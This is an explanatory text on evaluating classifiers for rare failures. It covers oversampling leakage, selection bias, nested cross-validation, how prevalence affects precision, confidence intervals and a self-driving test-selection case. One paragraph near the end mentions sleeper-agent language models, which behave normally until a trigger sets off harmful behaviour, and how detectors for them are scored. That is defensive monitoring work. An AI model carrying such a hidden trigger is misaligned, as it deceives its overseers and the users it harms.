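Cross-validation chose the largest and deepest forest when SMOTE was applied before the folds were split, and the smallest when it was applied inside them. Early SMOTE favours deep trees because they can memorise more of the training rows that are related to rows in the validation fold. The deep forest did have better test recall, but the difference was small (51 against 47 of 56 ill patients), and recall doesn't count false alarms. Applying SMOTE too early therefore doesn't always lead to a worse model, but the engineer can't tell whether it has, because all 12 forests had validation recalls between 93% and 98%.

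### Splits inside the learner

Some learners make their own validation split, so oversampled data can mislead an engineer who never runs cross-validation.

Each tree in a random forest leaves out about 37% of the rows. Each row can then be predicted using only the trees that didn't train on it, and the share of wrong predictions is the out-of-bag error. People use it instead of cross-validation because it doesn't require training extra models. After full oversampling of the running example, though, a tree that leaves out one copy of a failure almost certainly trains on another. A fully grown tree will therefore label the left-out row correctly even if the inputs are pure noise, and out-of-bag recall will be close to 100%. Class weights avoid this because each failure appears in only one row.

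Gradient boosting and neural networks are trained in rounds, and many programs stop when the score on a held-back part of the training rows stops improving. If the rows were oversampled beforehand, the held-back part contains copies of failures the model is training on, so memorising those failures keeps raising the score and training goes on too long. This can happen even if the engineer resamples correctly inside each training fold, because the program splits the rows after the resampling. The outer folds still score the resulting model correctly, but it has overfitted more than it had to. The engineer can prevent this by setting aside original rows before resampling and using them to decide when to stop, or by using class weights instead of oversampling.

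### Why the best of many scores is too high

Now suppose that nothing leaks, and that an engineer compares K models that all have the same true recall R. Each measured recall is R plus random noise with standard deviation σ. For two models with measured scores a and b,

larger score = (a + b)/2 + |a − b|/2

The first term averages R. The second is never negative, and for independent noise that follows a bell curve it averages σ/√π, or 0.56σ. The better of two scores is therefore too high by 0.56σ on average, although neither score is biased. For K models, the expected best score is

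R + m_K · σ

where m_K is 1.16 for five models, 1.54 for ten and 2.51 for a hundred. It grows slowly and stays below √(2 ln K).

Varma and Simon (2006), in *Bias in error estimation when using cross-validation for model selection*, make the argument without assuming a normal distribution. If each estimate is equally likely to be too good or too bad, the chance that the best of K independent estimates is too good is 1 − (1/2)^K, or 99.9% for ten models.

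Few failures make σ large. Recall measured on n failures has σ = √(R(1 − R)/n), so the number of safe runs has no effect on it. With a true recall of 80%:

| Failures scored | σ | Expected best recall of ten models |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12.6 points | 97% |
| 50 | 5.7 points | 88% |
| 500 | 1.8 points | 83% |

The first two figures in the last column are a little lower than the formula gives, because recall can't exceed 100%.

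In practice, the models are scored on the same failures and make many of the same mistakes, which reduces the bias. If ρ is the correlation between their scores, σ√(1 − ρ) replaces σ. A correlation of 0.75 halves the bias.

### How large the bias is in experiments

Varma and Simon simulated datasets of 40 patients, 20 in each class, with 6,000 random features unrelated to the class. They tuned one setting of a classifier called shrunken centroids, which assigns each case to the class with the nearer average, to minimize the 10-fold cross-validation error. The lowest error averaged 37.8% across datasets and was below 30% in 18.5% of them. The true error, measured on 20,000 new cases, was 50%. For a support vector machine with two settings tuned by leave-one-out cross-validation, the lowest cross-validation error averaged 41.7%.

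The bias is usually smaller with more data. Cawley and Talbot (2010), in *On Over-fitting in Model Selection and Subsequent Selection Bias in Performance Evaluation*, tested kernel ridge regression, which has two settings, on 13 benchmark datasets with 140 to 1,300 training cases. They compared choosing the settings once on all the data before 10-fold cross-validation with choosing them again inside each training fold. Choosing once gave a lower estimated error on every dataset, by 0.02 to 1.19 percentage points. Recall in the running example depends only on the 50 failures, so its sample size is closer to Varma and Simon's 40 patients.

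Selection can also make the model worse. Cawley and Talbot compared that classifier with a more flexible version that has a separate setting for every input. On a heart disease dataset with 13 inputs, the flexible version had a better selection score (37.0 against 42.6, lower is better) but a higher test error (22.8% against 16.7%). Over the 13 datasets, the flexible version was significantly better on only one. More settings give the search more ways to fit the noise in the validation scores. Cawley and Talbot suggest tuning fewer settings, stopping the search early or averaging over several good settings. In their simulations, increasing the validation set from 64 to 256 cases also brought the chosen settings closer to the best ones.

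The bias does not always cancel out when every learner gets the same treatment. Cawley and Talbot also examined a common shortcut, which tunes on the first five train-test splits and uses the median settings for every split. On 5 of the 13 datasets, it inflated the score of kernel ridge regression significantly more than that of a Gaussian process classifier.

### Choosing by test score or by seed

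Some people skip validation and choose the model that does best on the test set. Roth took 19 configurations of random forests, logistic regression and decision trees, drew some at random, and kept the one with the best test score. The best of ten had a ROC-AUC 0.040 higher on average than a configuration picked at random, and it was higher on 92% of the datasets. The gain was 0.022 for the best of five and 0.044 for the best of 19.

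Some of that gain may be real, since the winner can be better than a random pick. Roth estimates that about 90% of it was noise at the median dataset size of about 1,900 rows, and only 8% at 100,000 rows. The 90% is doubtful. Roth measured the noise by the gain from picking the best of ten random seeds, which fell from 0.059 at 2,000 rows to 0.007 at 5,000. Noise that shrinks with the square root of the sample size would have fallen only to 0.037, so the change of datasets between those two sizes may explain the steeper drop. The 0.040 gain is itself only a rough measure of inflation and real improvement together. The "best of one" configuration scored 0.021 below the baseline though both are random picks, so the two procedures must differ in something besides selection.

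Roth ran two experiments on reporting only the best random seed, the number that starts a program's random choices. In one, reporting the best of ten seeds raised ROC-AUC by 0.045. In the other, reporting the best seed raised ROC-AUC by 0.016 for random forests and did not change it for logistic regression.

Roth doesn't explain the difference, but the seed probably controlled different things in the two experiments. A seed can control the data split, the learner's random choices, or both. Logistic regression made no random choices in these experiments, but its score would have changed if the split had. Because its score didn't vary in the second experiment, that experiment must have kept the split fixed and varied only the learner's seed. The first probably varied the split as well, so its scores also depended on which cases landed in which fold. *Quantifying Inherent Randomness in Machine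 Learning Algorithms* (2022) measures the two effects separately by retraining each learner with 50 learner seeds on one split, and then with one learner seed on 50 splits.

Choosing the learner seed with the best score may yield a slightly better model, but choosing a split seed this way raises the score without improving the model, because the split seed changes only the test.

The random forest results fit the formula for the best of K scores closely. With σ set to 0.0104 to match the result for ten seeds:

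| Seeds tried | m_K | Predicted gain in ROC-AUC | Measured gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.16 | 0.012 | 0.012 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.016 | 0.016 |
| 25 | 1.97 | 0.020 | 0.021 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 0.023 | 0.024 |
| 100 | 2.51 | 0.026 | 0.026 |

Researchers repeatedly choose methods by their scores on the same public benchmark test sets, yet Bertran, Roth and Wu (2026) note in *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* that this has caused surprisingly little overfitting. (This is Aaron Roth, not the Simon Roth who ran the leakage experiments.) They investigate the hypothesis that successful strategies are highly compressible, meaning that they can be reproduced from a short description. There are at most 2^b descriptions of b bits, so a short description limits the number of candidates the search effectively chose between, which in turn limits the bias.

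Large test sets help too. With 10,000 test cases and an accuracy of 80%, σ is 0.4 points, and even the best of 1,000 equally good models would score only about 1.3 points above its true accuracy. For recall measured on 50 failures, σ is 14 times as large, so the good record of public benchmarks is little reason to trust scores on rare failures.

### Nested cross-validation

Nested cross-validation removes the selection bias by treating the choice of model as part of training. Suppose an engineer wants to choose among 12 forests using the running example of 1,000 runs and 50 failures:

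1. Divide the runs into five outer folds, each with 10 failures and 190 safe runs.
2. Set one outer fold aside. Divide the other 800 runs into five inner folds, each with 8 failures and 152 safe runs.
3. Cross-validate all 12 forests on the inner folds, oversampling only the training part each time, and pick the forest with the best average score.
4. Oversample the 800 runs, train the chosen forest on them and score it on the outer fold.
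5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for each outer fold, and average the five scores.

This takes 5 × (12 × 5 + 1) = 305 rounds of training. The outer folds don't influence the choice, so if a forest wins on the inner folds by luck, that luck doesn't raise its outer score.

The five rounds may pick different forests, which is acceptable because the score describes the whole procedure, including the choice of forest. To get a classifier for use, the engineer repeats the inner procedure on all 1,000 runs. *Cross-validation pitfalls when selecting and assessing regression and classification models* traces the method to the statistician Stone, who called it "cross-validatory assessment of the cross-validatory choice".

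When Varma and Simon used nested cross-validation for shrunken centroids on random data, the average error was 54.2%, compared with a true error of 50%. For the support vector machine on data with ten informative features, it was 35.3%, compared with 32.0%. They attribute these overestimates to training on 39 cases instead of 40, but that can't explain the result on random data, where the true error is 50% regardless of the number of training cases. A likelier cause is that their outer loop left out one case at a time. Austin and colleagues showed that this can push scores below chance, a problem that stratified outer folds avoid.

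A single test set also removes the bias, provided it isn't used to make any choices. *Machine learning algorithm validation with a limited sample size* reports that on random data, both nested cross-validation and a plain train-test split stayed at chance level at every sample size. A single test set needs less computation than nested cross-validation and measures the classifier that will be used, but its estimate is noisier. A fifth of the running example contains only 10 failures, which gives σ = 12.6 points for a recall of 80%, while nested cross-validation scores all 50.

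A single untouched test set is sufficient if it contains enough failures for the precision needed. With about 250 failures, an estimated recall of 80% has a 95% confidence interval of ±5 percentage points. A team with a simulator can often produce that many failures by simulating new runs after choosing a classifier, though at a prevalence of 5% this takes about 5,000 runs.

### The full procedure

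1. Group the rows by run, or by scenario if the classifier has to work on new scenarios.
2. Set aside whole groups as a test set, with the original mix of failures and safe runs. If that leaves too few failures to test on, use the outer loop of nested cross-validation instead, and carry out steps 3 to 6 inside it.
3. Divide the remaining groups into stratified folds.
4. For each candidate model, resample the training folds only, train, and predict the untouched fold. Include class weights and no resampling among the candidates.
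5. Choose the model by a score that counts false alarms as well as missed failures. Then choose the decision threshold from that model's predictions on the untouched folds.
6. Retrain the chosen model on everything outside the test set, resampled in the same way, and keep the threshold.
7. Score it once on the test set. If the result leads to further changes, the test set has become validation data, and the changed model needs a new one.

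In Python, the imbalanced-learn library takes care of the resampling in steps 4 and 6. In this example, `X_dev` and `y_dev` hold the data outside the test set, and `run_id` gives the run that each row came from:

```python
from imblearn.over_sampling import RandomOverSampler
from imblearn.pipeline import make_pipeline
from sklearn.ensemble import RandomForestClassifier
from sklearn.model_selection import GridSearchCV, StratifiedGroupKFold

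model = make_pipeline(RandomOverSampler(), RandomForestClassifier())
search = GridSearchCV(
    model,
    {"randomforestclassifier__max_depth": [4, 6, 10, 12]},
    cv=StratifiedGroupKFold(n_splits=5),
    scoring="average_precision",
)
search.fit(X_dev, y_dev, groups=run_id)
```

The pipeline joins the oversampler and the forest into one model. The search oversamples four folds, trains the model on them, and scores it on the fifth, which keeps its original rows because the pipeline skips the oversampler during scoring. The search then retrains the best-scoring model on all of `X_dev`, again with oversampling. The ordinary scikit-learn pipeline can't include an oversampler, because its steps must return one row for every row they receive. In R, tidymodels offers the same safeguard.

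The demonstration in imbalanced-learn's *Common pitfalls and recommended practices* only weakly supports the library's advice. It uses census data in which about 1% of people are high earners, and random undersampling instead of oversampling. Undersampling all the data before cross-validation gave a balanced accuracy of 0.724, compared with 0.698 on data held out beforehand. With the pipeline, the figures were 0.732 and 0.727. The documentation attributes the first gap to leakage, but undersampling creates no duplicate rows, and the gap of 0.026 is smaller than the standard deviation between folds (0.042).

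The pipeline doesn't prevent early stopping on oversampled rows or repeated use of the test set. Roth (2026), in *A Grammar of Machine Learning Workflows*, describes software with separate commands for scoring on validation and test data. People can repeat the validation command as often as they like, but the test command fails the second time. This limit lasts only for one session, so people can get around it by splitting the same data again in a new session. Roth has not yet tested whether the software reduces mistakes in practice.

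## What does a held-out test score say about the system in use?

Suppose an engineer follows that procedure, and on untouched test runs the classifier catches 90% of the failures and wrongly flags 5% of the safe runs. An operator who sees an alarm wants to know how likely it is to be real. This probability, the classifier's precision, depends on how common failures are where the classifier is used.

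### Precision follows prevalence

Take N cases with prevalence p. They include pN failures, of which the classifier flags a share equal to its recall, and (1 − p)N safe cases, of which it flags a share equal to its false positive rate. Dividing the true alarms by all alarms gives Bayes' rule:

precision = p × recall / (p × recall + (1 − p) × false positive rate)

For the classifier with 90% recall and a 5% false positive rate, the results per 100,000 cases are:

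| Prevalence | True alarms | False alarms | Precision | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 45,000 | 2,500 | 94.7% | 92.5% |
| 5% | 4,500 | 4,750 | 48.6% | 94.8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 4,995 | 1.8% | 95.0% |

When one case in a thousand is a failure, more than 98% of the alarms are false, yet accuracy is slightly higher than on the balanced set. To make half of the alarms real, the engineer would have to cut the false positive rate from 5% to 0.09% without losing recall.

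In *Prevalence Determines Precision*, Huang, Wan and Ou (2026) measured this effect on financial data. Their detector scans the price of a stock index future for jumps caused by official economic announcements. They ran it on three sets of candidate dates and checked every detection against the official calendars.

| Candidate dates | Number | Real announcements | Detections | Real detections | Precision |
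|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| US central bank meetings | 140 | 100% | 126 | 126 | 100% |
| First Friday of each month | 200 | 82% | 122 | 111 | 91% |
| Business days 6 to 16 of each month | 1,569 | 10.5% | 596 | 109 | 18% |

Someone who had tested the detector only on the first two sets would have expected a precision of about 95% on the third. Bayes' rule gives 17.7%, close to the measured 18.3%. The detector's false positive rate was 36% because its threshold was only ten times the typical one-second price movement, while random movements over the two minutes it examined are typically eleven times that one-second movement. Testing on the central bank dates couldn't reveal this rate, because every date had a real announcement and so false positives were impossible.

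This use of Bayes' rule requires recall and the false positive rate to stay the same when prevalence changes. Recall was 90% on the central bank dates and about 66% on the business days, and Huang and colleagues used each set's own recall in their predictions. If they had used 90% for the business days, their prediction would have been 23%, which is still far more accurate than 95%.

The assumption that the false positive rate stays the same when prevalence changes can fail badly with simulated runs. In the 9-bus grid dataset of Suprême and colleagues, adding thousands of runs with faults too short to cause instability would lower the prevalence of unstable runs. It would probably also lower the false positive rate, because the added runs are easy to recognise as safe.

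### Rebalancing the test set

A test score depends heavily on the mix of cases, which can be a reason to resample the test set to match the mix in use. *Bad practices in evaluation methodology relevant to class-imbalanced problems*, a 2018 paper, recommends a test set that resembles the real distribution as closely as possible, but notes that this is often impractical. For example, if one person in 10,000 has a disease, the test set needs about 10,000 healthy people for every patient.

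Brabec, Komárek and colleagues (2020), in *On Model Evaluation under Non-constant Class Imbalance*, advise against resampling the test set. They recommend estimating recall and the false positive rate from every test case, then using Bayes' rule to calculate precision at the prevalence expected in use. They compared the two approaches on an image classifier for agamas, a kind of lizard, which made up 0.1% of the test images. To estimate its performance at a prevalence of 1%, they either applied the formula to the full set or randomly discarded other images until agamas made up 1%. Across 30 repetitions of the discarding, the precision-recall curves differed considerably, although each was based on 5,000 images. This was because discarding nine tenths of the other images removed most of the evidence about false alarms.

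Copying test failures to balance the classes, as some of the papers that score models on resampled data do, also makes recall look more precise than it is. In the running example, a recall of 80% measured on 950 failure rows seems to have a margin of error of about ±2.5 percentage points, but those rows contain only 50 distinct failures, so the real margin is about ±11 points.

Changing the mix can also change which classifier looks better. Compare the classifier above with a more cautious one that has 60% recall and a 0.5% false positive rate:

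| Prevalence | F1, 90% recall and 5% false positives | F1, 60% recall and 0.5% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 92% | 75% |
| 5% | 63% | 71% |
| 1% | 26% | 57% |

Brabec and colleagues show that PR-AUC can reverse in the same way, even though it covers all thresholds. They recommend plotting such scores against prevalence instead of reporting a single value.

### Correcting for failures simulated on purpose

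Bayes' rule can correct a test score for a different failure rate in use, but only if the failures in the test set are representative of those in use. If an engineer simulates more runs in a dangerous region of the input space, the test set contains more failures, and most of them come from that region. Recall may be higher there than elsewhere, so the test score may overstate recall in use.

Sampling weights correct both problems. Each test run gets the weight f(x)/q(x), the density of its inputs in use divided by their density in the sample. The engineer then adds up weights instead of counting runs:

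recall = total weight of flagged failures / total weight of all failures

Suppose the engineer has 10,000 inputs drawn from the conditions expected in use. The engineer simulates all 1,000 that lie in a risky region and a random tenth of the other 9,000. Each run from the risky region has a weight of 1, and each of the other runs has a weight of 10.

| | Risky region | Elsewhere | Plain total | Weighted total |
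|---|---|---|---|---|
| Failures flagged | 70 | 2 | 72 | 90 |
| Failures missed | 10 | 3 | 13 | 40 |
| Safe runs flagged | 180 | 15 | 195 | 330 |
| Safe runs passed | 740 | 880 | 1,620 | 9,540 |
| Recall | 87.5% | 40% | 84.7% | 69.2% |
| False positive rate | 19.6% | 1.7% | 10.7% | 3.3% |
| Precision | 28.0% | 11.8% | 27.0% | 21.4% |

The plain totals overstate recall by 15 points because they underrepresent failures outside the risky region, and the classifier misses most of those failures. Using Bayes' rule with the plain recall, the plain false positive rate and the correct prevalence of 1.3% would give a precision of 9%, which is further from the weighted estimate than the uncorrected 27%.

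Weighting makes the estimate noisier. Five failures from outside the risky region carry 50 of the 130 units of failure weight, so one more or one fewer among them would noticeably change the recall. The effective sample size, commonly measured as (Σw)²/Σw², is about 29 failures rather than 85. Weighting also can't correct for inputs that the engineer had no chance of sampling.

Choosing the sampling probabilities well limits the noise. *Needle in a Haystack* (2020) presents a method for extremely imbalanced test sets that picks cases to label in batches and updates the sampling probabilities as labels come in. *Sample Efficient Model Evaluation* (2021) reports that Poisson sampling, in which each case has its own independent chance of selection, beats standard importance sampling for choosing which test cases to label. For simulated data, labelling a case means running the simulation, so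 these methods could save computing time.

The output of an automated search for failures is harder to weight, because the engineer needs to know how likely the search was to produce each run. In their commercial truck tests, Warner and colleagues also used a noise model meant as an upper bound on what an acceptable sensor could produce, rather than noise measured from real sensors. Even a correctly weighted collision rate would therefore be the rate under that noise model, not the rate on the road.

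### How much ten failures can show

A test set of 200 runs with a prevalence of 5% contains 10 failures. If the classifier catches 9 of them, its measured recall is 90%, but the 95% exact interval runs from about 55% to 99.7%. The lower limit is the recall R at which catching at least 9 of 10 would have a probability of only 2.5%:

10R⁹(1 − R) + R¹⁰ = 0.025, which gives R = 0.555

The upper limit is the recall at which missing at least one would have a probability of 2.5%, so 1 − R¹⁰ = 0.025 and R = 0.997. With the same measured recall, more failures narrow the interval:

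| Failures caught | Test runs needed at 5% prevalence | 95% exact interval for recall |
|---|---|---|
| 9 of 10 | 200 | 55% to 99.7% |
| 45 of 50 | 1,000 | 78% to 97% |
| 90 of 100 | 2,000 | 82% to 95% |
| 450 of 500 | 10,000 | 87% to 92% |

Precision is subject to this uncertainty and to uncertainty in the false positive rate. If the classifier also flags 10 of the 190 safe runs, the interval for its false positive rate is about 2.5% to 9.5%. At a prevalence of 5%, Bayes' rule gives a precision of 24% with the worst limit of each interval and 68% with the best. Brabec and colleagues point out that such a range has a lower confidence level than the two intervals used to calculate it. The probability that both intervals contain the true rates is at least 0.95², or about 90%.

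A perfect score has limits too. If the true miss rate is m, the chance of no misses in n independent failures is (1 − m)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives an upper 95% bound on the miss rate:

m = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

A classifier that catches all 10 test failures could therefore still have a miss rate of up to 26% (the approximation gives 30%), and one that catches all 50 could have a miss rate of almost 6%. Showing that a classifier misses fewer than 1% of failures takes about 300 test failures, all caught.

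The same bound applies to failures of the system itself. The 2,000 collision-free truck simulations are still consistent with a collision rate of up to 0.15% in that scenario, under that noise model. Showing that the rate is below 1 in 100,000 would take 300,000 such simulations, or about 164 days at the same speed.

### SDC-Scissor: one classifier, several mixes

*Machine Learning-based Test Selection for Simulation-based Testing of Self-driving Cars Software* (Birchler, Khatiri and colleagues, 2022) describes SDC-Scissor, a test-selection tool that predicts from the shape of a virtual road whether a simulated car will leave its lane. Its inputs include the road's length, the number of turns and the sharpest turn radius. Testers can skip simulations the car would probably pass.

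They randomly oversampled the rarer class in the training data and left the test data unchanged. In a separate experiment, they drew tests from pools with different shares of unsafe roads. In that experiment, they seem to have balanced the training set by leaving out safe tests, since it contains 2,034 of the 2,543 unsafe tests and the same number of safe ones. Neither method puts copies of the test data into the training data.

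The pools contained roughly 5%, 20%, 40% and 70% unsafe tests. Birchler and colleagues give full counts for logistic regression on the two extremes, added up over 30 rounds:

| | 5% pool | 70% pool |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe tests flagged | 40 | 263 |
| Unsafe tests missed | 10 | 48 |
| Safe tests flagged | 260 | 37 |
| Safe tests passed | 549 | 81 |
| Recall | 80% | 85% |
| False positive rate | 32% | 31% |
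| Precision | 13% | 88% |

Recall and the false positive rate are nearly the same in both pools, but precision is 74 points lower in the 5% pool. Applying Bayes' rule with only the rates from the 70% pool gives a predicted precision of 14% for tests drawn from the 5% pool.

A precision of 13% can still be useful here, because a false alarm leads to only one unnecessary simulation. To find ten unsafe tests in the 5% pool, random selection needed 171 simulations and SDC-Scissor needed 98.5 on average. The time spent on safe tests fell from 8,079 to 4,664 seconds. Fewer simulations could be saved in the 70% pool, where the number fell from 14 to 11.

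An earlier version of the paper, by Khatiri, Birchler and colleagues (2021), gives results by driving style, for a driving agent called BeamNG.AI at three levels of aggression and for a more careful agent called Driver.AI. These are the results for logistic regression, next to the accuracy of always predicting the more common class:

| Driver | Unsafe tests | Accuracy | Always the common class | Recall | False positive rate | Precision |
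|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Driver.AI | 19% | 56% | 81% | 57% | 44% | 23% |
| BeamNG.AI, cautious | 26% | 66% | 74% | 87% | 41% | 43% |
| BeamNG.AI, moderate | 45% | 71% | 55% | 65% | 22% | 78% |
| BeamNG.AI, reckless | 96% | 83% | 96% | 83% | 7% | 99.6% |

Accuracy is higher than that of the constant prediction only for the moderate driver. The 2021 abstract reports an accuracy of up to 93.4%, which comes from another classifier on the reckless driver, where calling every test unsafe would score 95.7%. The 7% false positive rate for that driver comes from one false alarm among about 15 safe tests, with an exact confidence interval from 0.2% to 32%.

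Khatiri and colleagues conclude that unsafe tests are harder to predict for cautious drivers. But much of the difference in precision between the moderate and the cautious driver comes from how often their tests are unsafe. If 26% of the moderate driver's tests were unsafe, as for the cautious driver, the same recall and false positive rate would give a precision of about 51% instead of 78%. Balanced accuracy is almost the same for both drivers, at 72% and 73%.

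Bayes' rule also shows that the moderate driver's results are inconsistent. The published recall, false positive rate and precision can all be correct only if about 55% of the test cases were unsafe, not 45%. The counts of safe and unsafe tests may have been swapped.

### When the driver changes

Birchler and colleagues also trained classifiers on one driving agent and tested them on the other. A random forest trained on BeamNG.AI's moderate setting had an accuracy of 44% on Driver.AI, and one trained on Driver.AI had 43% on BeamNG.AI. Forests tested on new cases from the agent they were trained on scored 57% on Driver.AI and 69% on BeamNG.AI, so training on the other agent lowered accuracy by 13 and 26 points respectively. These within-agent scores are a fairer baseline than the first two forests' training accuracy, which was 100% for both.

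The two agents drove the same virtual roads. If a test road was also in the training data, a forest with 100% training accuracy would repeat the other agent's label for that road. Its test accuracy would then be the share of roads on which the two agents had the same outcome. That share is the same whichever agent is used for training, which would explain why 44% and 43% are so close. Two unrelated sets of labels with these failure rates would agree about half the time, so on this reading, knowing where one agent fails does not help predict where the other will.

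When Birchler and colleagues combined both agents' data, the same road could also appear in both the training set and the test set, with one agent's run in each. They don't describe grouping the data by road. Because the agents disagree so often, the overlap would probably lower the test score rather than raise it. Random forests scored 56% on the combined data.

Khatiri and colleagues cut the moderate driver's roads into 74,976 segments, about 3% of them unsafe, and gave the classifier the shape of each segment and its neighbours. Again they describe no grouping by road, so neighbouring segments with overlapping inputs could be in both the training and test sets. This may not have helped the classifier much, because an unsafe segment usually has safe neighbours, so copying their label would misclassify it.

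The best segment classifier had an accuracy of 85% and a recall of 90%, but a precision of only 4%. If 3.4% of the test segments had been unsafe, the same recall and false positive rate would have given a precision of 17%. The published 4% implies that only about 0.7% were unsafe. The test set would have that share if 80% of the unsafe segments and an equal number of safe ones went into training and everything else into testing. Balancing the training data can therefore distort the mix of safe and unsafe segments in the test set, even when nobody resamples it.

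### Which scores to report

| Score | Changes with prevalence? | Main limitation |
|---|---|---|
| Confusion matrix | the counts and precision do, recall and the false positive rate do not | describes one threshold |
| Recall at a fixed false positive rate | no | needs many safe cases if the rate is low |
| PR-AUC | yes | means little without the prevalence |
| Calibration | yes | does not show how well the scores separate the classes |
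| Expected cost | yes | requires an estimate of what each error costs |
| ROC-AUC | no | includes false positive rates that nobody would accept |

The confusion matrix is the most useful of these to readers, because they can use it to compute other scores, substitute their own prevalence and calculate the intervals. The inconsistencies in the SDC-Scissor results could be found only because the papers report enough rates to check against one another.

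The online post *PSA* recommends reporting the recall of AI misbehaviour detectors at false positive rates of 0.1%, 1% and 5%. It responds to a blog post by the AI company Anthropic about detecting sleeper agents, which are models that behave normally until a trigger sets off harmful behaviour. Anthropic's detectors were hard to tell apart by ROC-AUC because they all scored about 97% to 99%. The recommendation comes from research on privacy attacks, where an attack that confidently exposes one person in a thousand is more serious than one that does slightly better than chance on everybody, even if both have the same ROC-AUC.

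Two detectors can have the same ROC-AUC but catch very different shares of failures at a low false positive rate. Suppose detector A scores 90% of failures higher than any safe run and scores the other 10% at random. Detector B scores every failure above 95% of the safe runs but below the remaining 5%. Both have a ROC-AUC of 0.95. At a false positive rate of 1%, A catches about 90% of the failures and B catches none. If failures are rare and people have to investigate every alarm, only A is useful.

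Measuring recall at such low false positive rates requires many safe cases. Brabec and colleagues note that with 10,000 safe cases, a false positive rate of 0.1% corresponds to ten false alarms, and a few more or fewer would change the estimate substantially. The running example has 950 safe runs, so 0.1% is about one false alarm.

PR-AUC does separate the two detectors. At a prevalence of 5%, A scores about 0.92 and B about 0.32. *A Closer Look at AUROC and AUPRC* (2024) gives formulas that explain why. Place the threshold at the score of a randomly chosen failure, and let FPR be the false positive rate there. Then, on average over failures,

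ROC-AUC = 1 − average of FPR

PR-AUC = 1 − (1 − p) × average of (FPR / share of all cases flagged)

The division gives false alarms more weight at strict thresholds, where the classifier flags few cases. B's false alarms all have the highest scores, so they count heavily.

Expected cost relates the errors to the decision. In the framework of Flores, Schiff and colleagues (2025), in *A Consequentialist Critique of Binary Classification Evaluation*, acting on an alarm costs a fraction c of the loss from an unhandled failure. A false alarm wastes c. A miss costs 1 − c, because it incurs the loss but saves the cost of acting. The expected cost per case is

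c × (1 − p) × false positive rate + (1 − c) × p × (1 − recall)

With c = 0.05, a miss counts as much as 19 false alarms. The classifier in the running example has 95 false alarms and 10 misses, so its total loss, measured in false alarms, is 95 + 10 × 19 = 285. Never raising an alarm would give a loss of 50 × 19 = 950. At a prevalence of 0.1%, the same classifier with the same threshold would have a loss of about 104 per 1,000 runs, compared with only 19 for never raising an alarm. The classifier would then need a stricter threshold to be worth using.

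Accuracy is the special case c = 0.5, in which a miss and a false alarm count equally. Flores and colleagues used a language model to survey 2,610 papers from three 2024 conferences and found that accuracy was the most common score for two-class problems at two of the conferences.

If nobody knows the exact costs, Flores and colleagues recommend averaging over a plausible range. The Brier score averages the expected cost over every c from 0 to 1, assuming that people set the threshold at c. Critics object that this includes cost ratios no doctor would consider, so Flores and colleagues offer a version limited to a chosen range, such as 5% to 20%. Better calibration improves these scores, because a threshold of c makes sense only if the predicted probabilities are right for the cases in use. *Deployment of Image Analysis Algorithms under Prevalence Shifts* (2023) reports that recalibrating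 to the new prevalence kept decisions close to optimal across 30 medical imaging tasks, even when that prevalence was estimated approximately.

ROC-AUC remains useful when the task is to rank cases and the budget is uncertain. For example, a team with a pool of simulated driving tests may want to run the riskiest ones first and continue until time runs out. The team doesn't need a threshold or a probability, and Flores and colleagues consider ROC-AUC suitable for such decisions. If the team knows it can run exactly 100 tests, the number of failures among the 100 highest-scored tests is a more direct measure. ROC-AUC also allows comparisons between datasets with different failure shares, if the kinds of failures and safe cases are similar.
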